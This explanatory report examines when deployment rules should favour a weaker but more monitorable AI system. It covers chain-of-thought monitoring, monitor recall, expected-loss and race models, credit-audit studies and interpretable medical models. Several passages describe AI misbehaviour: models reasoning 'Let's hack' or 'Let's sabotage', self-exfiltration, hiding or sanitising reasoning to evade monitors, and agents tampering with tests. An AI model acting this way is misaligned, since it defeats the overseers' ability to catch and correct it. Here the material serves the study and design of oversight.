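# When deployment rules should favour a weaker but more monitorable AI system

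## What the choice between capability and monitorability involves

An organisation using AI to review insurance claims or fix software faults can sometimes get the same quality of work in two ways. It can run a large language model that reasons briefly before answering, or a smaller one that reaches the same score by writing out much more of its reasoning. The smaller model's extra text takes time and computing power to produce, but it gives anyone checking the work more to read. If the large model scores slightly higher, the organisation has to decide how much performance to give up for the extra evidence.

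Capability is how well a system performs the tasks people give it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, defines monitorability in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) as how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Sometimes one system is better on both counts, but the choice becomes difficult when the more capable system is harder to monitor.

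### How a reasoning model writes, and what the text is worth

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits its depth (the amount of computation that fits into one step). A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to jotting down working in a hard maths problem. Suppose a model cannot multiply 47 by 86 in one step. It can write that 47 times 80 is 3,760, then that 47 times 6 is 282, and then add the two results, because each line it writes becomes part of the input to the next step. Researchers call this written working the chain of thought, or CoT.

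*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why written reasoning matters so much in the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems. When the model generates a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down. Any long enough sequence of dependent reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, and the chain of thought serves as working memory.

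The chain of thought is also useful as evidence because of how developers train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. Training pushes models to make their final answers look helpful and harmless, but puts little of this pressure on the chain of thought. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that models have learned to keep out of their answers, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues give examples as blunt as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

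The text is still an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. Anything the model can work out within a single step does not appear in it. A model could also, in principle, use words with private meanings that no reader can decode, although models mostly use language as people do because they learn strong habits from human writing. Even on a hard task, the text might show only the innocent part of the reasoning.

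Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. Sometimes the model *needs* to write out its reasoning to do the task, and sometimes it merely *tends* to. The tendency can still expose a good deal, but it can fade with training or disappear if the model has a reason to hide something. A chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is therefore most reassuring on tasks that the model could not do without writing out its reasoning. It is unclear whether the most serious harms all involve such tasks. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, probably takes planning, but a system with enough access could do damage with one badly chosen action.

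The same reasoning applies to the two models described at the start. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that a bigger model may need fewer written steps, since more of its computation happens in activations, the internal numbers that nobody can read as text. The smaller model has to write out more of its steps. But a longer text is only weak evidence that a model is easier to monitor, because the model can fill the text with padding and leave out the reasoning that produced its answer. It is more useful to compare the problems a reader could catch from each model's text.

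### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People use "transparent" and "explainable" for systems that have little in common, so this report relies mainly on the narrower terms monitorability, legibility, faithfulness and interpretability.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. The monitor may be a person, but developers now commonly use another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the monitor, since the same agent is easier to catch when the monitor is better at interpreting the evidence or has access to more of it.

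Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning as written. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. For legibility, they assume the reader is the user who asked the question, so a chain of thought wholly in another language gets 0, though it can still get full marks for coverage. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, occasionally switched to Chinese whatever language the user had written in. An English-speaking user could not read such a passage, but a monitor that reads Chinese could easily flag a dangerous plan in it, so the model is monitorable even though its reasoning is illegible to that user. Conversely, reasoning in fluent English is legible but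 not monitorable if it leaves out the consideration that decided the answer.

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by giving a model a question it cannot solve, along with a clue to the answer, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions using the clue. METR, which evaluates AI models, distinguishes a strict standard from a relaxed one in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. In an invented example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that the numbers came from a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and gives 23. This reasoning is unfaithful by the strict standard because it never mentions the clue, but it passes the relaxed standard because it includes every major step of the calculation.

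A monitor may need even less than that. METR built a detector that was given the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. Its recall, the share of real cases it flagged, averaged 99% even on clues so easy that the models could use them without writing anything down. It also wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. These were 2025 models in an artificial task, where using a clue stood in for reasoning that a developer would want to catch, so the figures do not carry over to deployed agents. They do show that a model can be both unfaithful and monitorable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that found the reverse, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors.

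The difference matters in practice to anyone drafting a rule, because a tester can measure detection by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor finds. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, since that would require comparing the text with a complete reading of the model's internal computation.

Interpretability, in the sense that matters for credit scores and medical risk scores, concerns the decision rule itself. Imagine a lender's scorecard that adds two points for each missed payment in the past year and one point if the account is less than two years old, and refuses the loan at four points. Anyone holding the card can work out every decision it will ever make. It has no chain of thought, so the question of faithful reasoning never comes up. A large reasoning model is the other way round: its text may let a monitor catch it cheating,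 while its decision rule lies spread across billions of numerical parameters that no one can read as a rule. (Researchers also use "interpretability" for methods that examine those internals. Such methods have not yet made a large model readable in the way a scorecard is.)

A simple model is not always interpretable in practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term "black box" both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary ones. If a lender keeps its three-line scorecard secret, the scorecard is a black box to the applicant but not to the lender's own auditor.

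After an opaque model makes a decision, its owner can use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation, such as a list of the inputs that seem to have mattered most. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) stresses the difference between explaining a black box this way and building a model that people can interpret from the start. The scorecard's rule is the calculation itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the model's calculation, so someone has to show that the two match. Rudin argues that relying on such explanations in high-stakes settings perpetuates bad practice.

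A chain of thought does not fit neatly into either description. When the model needs the text to do the task, the text is part of the computation. On an easy task, the text may rationalise an answer the model had already reached. It then has the weakness of a post hoc explanation, without a separate method behind it. Researchers do not always make this distinction. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated them as a way to make the model interpretable. The counts were 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for those on autonomous systems.

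### Three forms of the choice

The most familiar form of the choice is to deploy a different model. A bank can use a scorecard instead of a neural network, and a software firm can pick the smaller reasoning model. If a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest that its developer might prefer an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the decline. Some developers would go further and give sensitive work to a trusted model, one they judge too weak to subvert oversight or understand well enough to rely on it not to. In all these cases both models exist, so testers can run them on the same tasks under the same monitor and compare their capability and monitorability.

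An operator can also keep the same model and raise its reasoning effort for sensitive tasks. Many reasoning models have this setting, which controls how much they write before answering. This is the easiest option to try and to undo. Its effect is limited because the model's parameters stay the same, so the model can still do anything it could already do without writing. Choosing between a large model and a small one that writes more changes both the model and the setting, so a fair test would vary them one at a time.

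In the third form, a developer forgoes a training method or an architecture altogether. Recurrent depth is the current example. It runs the same text through a model's layers several times, so the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) covered safety researchers' alarm over its reported use in OpenAI's Astra model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods give similar insight. It also advises against training the reasoning text to "look nice", because a model may learn to tidy its written reasoning without changing its behaviour.

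Architecture is only one place where this happens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also examines pretraining, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated data. It tracks two rough proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability (what a model can do without writing any reasoning) and CoT controllability (how far a model can shape its written reasoning on demand). A rise in either suggests that monitorability may be falling.

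Forgoing a method is the hardest of the three to judge. The developer often has to decide before the model exists, with only small prototypes to compare, and may give up more than capability. Process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as good answers, could make a model behave better but make its text less reliable as evidence of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that a large gain in alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) could justify a small loss of monitorability, and the Frontier Model Forum allows for the same exception. A flat ban on training the chain of thought would rule out that trade-off.

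### What a deployment rule is, and who can set one

A deployment rule specifies in advance which system an organisation may use for a given purpose, and under what conditions. For example, a lender might refuse loans only with a model whose whole decision rule it can print. Another rule might bar an agent from changing live servers unless a monitor whose recall has been tested reads the agent's reasoning first. A major reason to have such rules is to keep people from making these decisions in a hurry.

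The developer has the most options because it controls the architecture and training as well as the finished product. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh monitorability scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, and to publish the scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A customer can choose only among the models and settings on sale, and may not see the raw chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend disclosing it publicly, arguing that public scrutiny would push developers to sanitise the text. A customer's rule may therefore have to depend on evidence that only the seller holds.

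Sector regulators set conditions for particular uses of AI. In finance, the concern is usually explainability, which the Bank for International Settlements' *Managing explanations* (2025) defines as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. A bank could meet that standard with a post hoc explanation or an interpretable model, unless the regulator specifies which. State bodies may also issue non-binding advice. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) does not seek to mandate requirements and offers AISI's expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

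A legislature can bind all competitors at once, which could help with a coordination problem described in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo. All developers might be better off if everyone kept monitorable architectures, but each may abandon them for fear that a rival will do so first. How strong a remedy is needed depends on the "monitorability tax", the extra compute or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a system monitorable. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements between companies might work. A large tax could call for domestic law or an international agreement, with some way to verify compliance.

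Even a binding law would leave out unreleased models if it covered only products on sale. Developers use these models for their own research, where a failure of oversight could do as much harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that independent evaluators verify how much reasoning the architectures of near-frontier models let them do without writing it out. The proposal includes every general-purpose internal model, even a research prototype, that is at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier.

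## Formal arguments about when the weaker system is the better choice

People who set deployment rules have to weigh a small gain on every task against a large loss on very few tasks. A simple model of expected loss makes this comparison explicit. The model used here is an unpublished illustration with invented numbers.

### The break-even cost of a missed failure

Call the more capable system A and the more monitorable one B. Each task has a net value V, after the costs of running the system, monitoring it and dealing with whatever the monitor flags. The system misbehaves on a task with probability p, and the monitor has a recall of r. A failure that the monitor misses costs L. On average a task is worth V − p(1 − r)L, so B is the better choice when

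L > (V_A − V_B) / [p_A(1 − r_A) − p_B(1 − r_B)]

as long as the denominator is positive. The numerator is the value the organisation gives up on each task by choosing B, and the denominator is the number of missed failures it avoids per task.

Suppose the stronger system, A, is worth 2 units more per task than the more monitorable system, B. Both misbehave once in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 60% of A's failures and 90% of B's. Over 10,000 tasks, each system misbehaves about ten times, and the monitor misses about four of A's failures and one of B's. Choosing B gives up 20,000 units and prevents about three missed failures, so B is better if each missed failure does more than about 6,667 units of harm. If a unit is a dollar, a badly worded email does far less harm than that, while deleting a customer database probably does more.

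A rule that picks the system with the higher recall can pick the more dangerous one. If A misbehaves five times less often (p_A = 0.0002), the monitor misses 0.8 failures per 10,000 tasks from A, fewer than the one it misses from B. The denominator is then negative, so A is the better choice however large L is.

In practice nobody knows p exactly. Suppose the evidence leaves an evaluator thinking that p_A is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.002. The average is 0.0011, which is higher than B's rate, and the threshold falls to about 5,882. An even chance that A is safer than B is not enough to favour A above that threshold, because expected loss depends on the average rate, and most of that average comes from the higher possibility. To prefer A however large L is, the evaluator would have to be about 97% sure that the lower rate is correct.

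### What a clean record proves

Testers can try to become that sure by running A on many tasks and counting its failures, but they can count only the failures they detect. Low recall therefore weakens the evidence about p as well as letting more failures through.

When no adverse event is seen among n patients, medical researchers conventionally put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. Reviewers also have to ask how thorough the search for adverse events was. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example, in which zero reported burglaries mean much more if 99% of a city's residents responded than if 10% did.

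For an AI system, the 3/n limit applies to the failures that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags a share r of all failures, the limit on all failures is 3/(nr), and the limit on missed failures is (1 − r) times that. After 10,000 tasks without a flag, the limit on missed failures is two per 10,000 tasks for A and a third of one for B, so the same record allows for six times as many missed failures with A.

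The evaluator who began with even odds on A's two possible rates faces the same difficulty. At a recall of 60%, the evaluator needs about 3,300 tasks without a flag to become 97% sure that A has the lower rate. The number is about 2,200 at 90% recall and nearly 20,000 at 10%.

These calculations treat the monitor's recall as a known constant, which it rarely is. *CURA* (2026) tested a monitor for agents that operate computers, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that spanned several applications but only 22% on browser tasks. These were failures to complete the work, not deliberate misbehaviour. If a monitor cannot detect one kind of failure, more testing with it will never reveal that kind, and a clean record is not evidence that such failures are absent unless some further assumption is made. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown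 Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assumes that an imperfect labeller still obtains the true label some of the time.

### False alarms, irreversible harm and learning

A monitor can reach high recall by flagging almost everything. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language-model judge that could see three steps of context caught 57.9% of the runs in which an agent broke a safety rule, but also flagged 47.1% of safe runs. False alarms matter more when misbehaviour is rare. If one task in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about 110 false alarms for every correct one.

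V should account for the staff time spent checking false alarms. If monitoring B produces ten more false alarms per 100 tasks than monitoring A, and each takes 5 units of staff time, B loses another 0.5 units per task, and the threshold rises from 6,667 to about 8,333. A rule that sets a minimum recall should therefore also set a maximum false-alarm rate, or the two systems' recall figures will not be comparable.

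If an action cannot be undone, r should count only the failures caught before the damage, so a database deletion found in the next day's log would not count. In *SafetyDrift*, a simple keyword monitor caught only 44.7% of the violations, partly because it could not react until the agent called a dangerous tool, which was often too late.

Irreversibility also changes the value of waiting. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result that keeping the ability to act differently later has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. But some harms come to light only through use. Gans (2024) models this case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and finds that adopting an AI system can be worthwhile despite an expected loss in the first period if the decision can be reversed.

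Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 per period, and the planner values the next period at 90% of this one. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If the planner then learns whether the system is harmful and can withdraw it if so, the second period adds 0.63 on average, for a total gain of 0.43. If withdrawal is impossible, full adoption loses an average of 0.38 over the two periods.

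Gans assumes that full adoption always reveals the harm. If a monitor instead reveals it only with some probability (the monitor's recall), the gain from the reversible trial drops to 0.35 at 90% recall and 0.11 at 60%. Below about 47%, the trial is no longer worth running. The argument for deploying a system to learn whether it is harmful is therefore weak when the harm would be hard to detect.

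People can also learn about a technology by waiting while others study it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and for a firm that knows more than its regulator. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how fast the firm can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. For the choice between A and B, this suggests using A on a small scale at first and expanding as evidence comes in. But the cap responds only to what the regulator learns, so a system that is hard to monitor would stay at a small scale for longer.

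Catching a failure also lets developers fix its cause. Suppose one catch is enough to fix a recurring fault. Before that catch, the monitor will miss an average of (1 − r)/r instances of the fault, which is 0.67 for A and 0.11 for B. The monitor therefore misses six times as many instances with A as with B, compared with four times as many if nothing were fixed. This strengthens the case for B, unless the fix merely teaches the model to hide the behaviour.

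### Why a firm may choose differently from society

So far L has been the total loss from a missed failure, whoever bears it. A firm usually bears only part of that loss. Suppose L is 20,000 and the firm bears a tenth of it. For society, the expected loss per task is 8 with A and 2 with B, so B's extra safety is worth 6 units, which exceeds the 2 units of lost performance. For the firm, the same safety is worth only 0.6 units, so it chooses A. It would choose B only if L exceeded about 66,667. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly concludes that market adoption of a technology is inefficient when firms do not bear all the damage they cause.

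Making firms liable for the full loss helps only if they can pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the legal term "judgment-proof" to injurers without enough assets to compensate their victims, and notes that large firms can be judgment-proof too. A firm with assets of 5,000 can lose at most 5,000 in one failure, which is below the threshold of 6,667, so it would choose A even if L were a million. Compulsory insurance can help by charging the firm for expected losses in advance. But to set the premium, the insurer must estimate how many failures go uncaught, which is harder for the less monitorable system.

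A firm may also choose A by mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide when to hand tasks to AI, and finds that those who overestimate the AI's success rate delegate too much and produce lower-quality work. Firms may also become more tempted to skip checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people verify it, which rewards firms for deploying unchecked output.

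Competition can push a firm to choose A even if it would otherwise prefer B. Suppose L rises to 100,000, so that the firm bears 10,000 of each missed failure. Without a rival, the firm chooses B, because A adds 2 units of value but 3 units of expected loss. Now suppose it has an identical rival, and that a firm using A takes business worth 4 units per task from a firm using B. Whatever the rival does, switching to A gains the firm 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 units. Both firms therefore switch, and neither takes business from the other. Compared with both keeping B, each firm is 1 unit worse off per task and society is 28 units worse off.

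*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes such a race to the bottom, in which AI companies cut spending on safety until winning is barely worth it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support, as players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. However, the game was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis.

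Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of competition on how fast labs develop more capable models. Gan considers three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule bound them all, it would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest from each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the size of the difference means little outside it. For deployment rules, Gan's more useful conclusion is that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it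 would from a common rule.

Rival firms can have reason to hold back instead of racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, only holding back is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. A developer that secretly adopted a less monitorable architecture would have the same advantage.

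These race models concern the speed of development, and neither includes a choice between two finished systems. They do support the idea that a common rule can change which system firms choose. In the example with two firms, requiring both to use B would leave both better off. The case for such a rule is weaker when a failure mainly hurts the firm that caused it, because that firm already has a reason to make the right choice.

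### When auditing a complex model works better than requiring a simple one

A regulator worried about a stronger but less monitorable system could ban it, or could let firms use it and check the aspects of its behaviour most likely to cause trouble. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare these two policies for predictive models, such as those used for credit scoring.

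One formal argument concerns a regulator overseeing a lender. The lender wants its scores to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator partly disagrees about what the scores should be, perhaps because it wants smaller differences between racial groups. The lender's model may be too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator sees only a simplified description of it. This description is the weighted sum of a few chosen variables that best fits the model's scores. The regulator can dictate those weights, and the lender decides everything else about the model.

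Suppose a lender's score depends on past defaults and on whether the applicant has a credit line secured on a home. An audit that describes the score only in terms of past defaults lets the regulator control how defaults count, but the lender can still treat the credit line as it likes. If the regulator and the lender disagree about the credit line, the audit has covered the wrong factor.

The alternative is to allow only models that are simple enough for the regulator to read completely. The regulator then controls the whole score, but the score can no longer use most of the information about applicants. Write f for the lender's ideal score and f* for the regulator's. The first theorem states that auditing a complex model is better for the regulator when

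(the part of f − f* that the audit variables cannot capture) < (the part of f* that a simple model cannot capture)

with both sides measured as average squared error. The left side is the disagreement that survives the audit. The right side is the accuracy that the regulator itself would lose by insisting on simplicity. A ban on complex models therefore makes sense when the two parties' aims differ in a large or complicated way, or when a simple model is nearly as good anyway. If they agree about every individual's risk and differ only over which population matters most, a fully flexible model already suits both and simplicity only does harm.

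Blattner and colleagues' second theorem shows that a regulator does better to audit the variables that best predict the disagreement, f − f*, than to summarise as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible, as many explanation tools try to do. If the concern is a gap between racial groups, for instance, the audit should concentrate on variables associated with group membership, even if other variables predict default better.

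They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, to predict default within two years from 518 variables. The simple model was a weighted sum of five variables. The table shows results on files held back from training, for a regulator who wants a smaller gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants.

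| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general-purpose audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap, and the model used under it still predicted better than either simple model. Requiring a simple model would have given the lender worse forecasts and the regulator a larger gap.

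In a second test, the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession. The complex model with a targeted audit had a lower error than the simple model the regulator would have chosen, both in the recession (0.1555 against 0.1752) and in good times (0.1246 against 0.1333). A lender free to choose its own simple model would have had an even lower error in good times (0.1044). The recession was artificial, since the test assumed that a group of 50,000 previously rejected applicants would all default in it.

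The size of the advantage depends heavily on what counts as simple. A plain linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. Most of the five-variable model's disadvantage therefore came from discarding 513 variables rather than from using a weighted sum. The main conclusions held with ten and twenty variables. Still, the test is evidence against very short scorecards, and much weaker evidence about longer models whose every weight an auditor can print. In the 2024 revision of the paper, Blattner and colleagues state more directly that complex models should be allowed only if the disagreement is limited and they perform sufficiently better than simple ones.

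The advice to aim an audit at the likely disagreement carries over well to AI agents. Someone worried that a coding agent will tamper with its tests learns more from a monitor built to detect tampering than from a general summary of the agent's work. The comparison of squared errors carries over less well, for three reasons:

- The regulator in the model knows what the disagreement is about, whereas an agent may fail in a way nobody thought to look for.
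- A credit score is a fixed formula, so an auditor can run it on thousands of files and calculate the description exactly. An agent acts in new situations, and its chain of thought is not a calculated summary of what it does.
- Squared error averages over many ordinary decisions, while the case for B in the expected-loss model rests on a few very costly ones.

An agent, unlike a credit-scoring model, might also adapt to the audit. The recall figures in *CURA* come from agents that were not trying to evade the monitor. A targeted check before deployment is therefore not enough for agents. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates when a rule applies from when someone checks compliance, and either can happen before training, before deployment or after deployment. A rule for agents could apply before deployment and still require checks while the agent is working.

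Regulators should not always accept limited access to a firm's model. Blattner and colleagues allow that a firm may withhold its full model to protect trade secrets, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that firms' appeals to trade secrecy can hide self-serving behaviour. If regulators can demand more access, their audits improve and the case for banning complex models weakens further.

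### What simple rules can cost the people they judge

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that simplicity reduces fairness under certain conditions, although people often favour simple models because they expect them to be fairer, or at least easier to check for unfairness.

The model concerns a selection process, such as college admissions. Each applicant has a list of features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. How qualified an applicant is depends only on the features, not on the group. The disadvantaged group has fewer of the features that lead to high qualifications, in the sense that for any two sets of features, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is higher for the set with the better qualifications. A technical assumption rules out coincidences in which different sets of applicants have exactly the same average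 qualification.

A *simple* rule sorts applicants into classes, each defined by the values of some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a class the class average as their score. Short decision trees and scores built on a few variables work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by the average qualification of those it admits (efficiency) and the share of them from the disadvantaged group (equity).

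Their first theorem is that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as efficient and equitable however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places. The second theorem is that if a rule ignores group membership and lumps together applicants with different qualifications, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable.

A version of their own example shows why. It has 1,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged group, who are qualified only if they have both good grades and a good essay. In the advantaged group, 90% have good grades and 80% have a good essay. In the disadvantaged group, 10% have good grades and 20% have a good essay. Grades and essay quality are independent within each group. A college that looks only at grades puts 500 applicants in its top category, 450 of them advantaged and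 50 disadvantaged. Of these, 360 advantaged and 10 disadvantaged applicants also have good essays.

If the college has 100 places and fills them at random from this class, it can expect to admit 74 qualified students and 10 disadvantaged ones. Now suppose it uses the essays, which it ignored before, to identify the 10 disadvantaged applicants who have both good grades and good essays. If it admits them first and fills the other 90 places at random from the rest of the class, it can expect about 76 qualified students and 17 disadvantaged ones.

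The same figures illustrate the second theorem. Among applicants with good grades, 80% of the advantaged group are qualified but only 20% of the disadvantaged group. A college that cares only about quality and cannot see essays would fill all 100 places from the advantaged group, because this raises the expected number of qualified students from 74 to 80. If it could see the essays, it would not have this reason to consider group membership.

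The theorem does not mean that the most accurate model is also the most equitable. With 370 places, a perfectly accurate ranking admits all 370 qualified applicants, of whom 10 (2.7%) are disadvantaged. Under the rule based on grades alone, 10% of those admitted would have been disadvantaged. The rule that improves on the simple one in both accuracy and equity may have to treat the groups differently on purpose, as the college did when it took the 10 disadvantaged applicants first, and anti-discrimination law may forbid that. The improvement the theorem guarantees could also be tiny.

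Several assumptions limit the argument's use. It assumes that the true qualifications are known, so it does not account for how simplicity avoids the errors that complex models make when they learn from limited data. It also leaves out the main reason for wanting an interpretable model, which is that a biased rule is easier to find and correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that simplification is only one route to interpretability and that other definitions of simplicity might give different results.

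For AI agents, the theorem applies if a rule forces the agent to ignore relevant information. An insurer that made its claims agent decide from three boxes on a form would sort claimants into coarse classes, and people with strong but unusual claims could lose out. The theorem does not apply to the choice between a large reasoning model and a smaller one that writes more, because both can read the whole claim and the smaller one need not give everyone in a class the same score. The smaller model may still treat some groups worse, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this, so someone would have to test for it.

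## Experiments comparing interpretable and opaque predictive models

Blattner and colleagues' credit test is mainly evidence about very short scorecards, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a well-built interpretable model has to lose when it can use all the data. It also doesn't show whether people who can read a model catch more of its errors. Researchers have tested both questions, mostly on tables of data about patients, borrowers, students and houses.

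### The pneumonia data

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers at several institutions trained models in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

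Researchers on the project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. One rule it learned was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if hospitals had used a model with this rule to decide who needed a bed, they could have sent patients with asthma home.

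The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix this fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. So the project used logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

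Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. Those patients had received the same care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their deaths more accurately than one that did not.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a newer kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model. It has a separate curve for each feature, and a patient's total risk score is the sum of their scores on these curves. An extended version also includes some pairs of features, shown as heat maps. The team tested both versions on 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each, and on the larger task of predicting which of nearly 300,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

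| Model | Interpretable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions beat both opaque models on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. The comparison includes no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. The additive method's developers ran these tests themselves, using the opaque methods available at the time.

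The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this is visible in its asthma graph, which a doctor can remove or redraw. The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, which had gone unnoticed in the 1990s project. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. None of this improves the AUC, and correcting the asthma graph would probably lower it slightly on these patients, because that removes a pattern that really was in the data.

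The readmission model is harder to call interpretable because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues listed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A doctor could check one prediction this way, but a faulty term that affects only a few patients could easily go unnoticed.

### Rudin's argument and the FICO challenge

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and missed payments. She argues that complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data once it is well prepared. In her work on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data.

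Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Having more factors to enter also gives staff more chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

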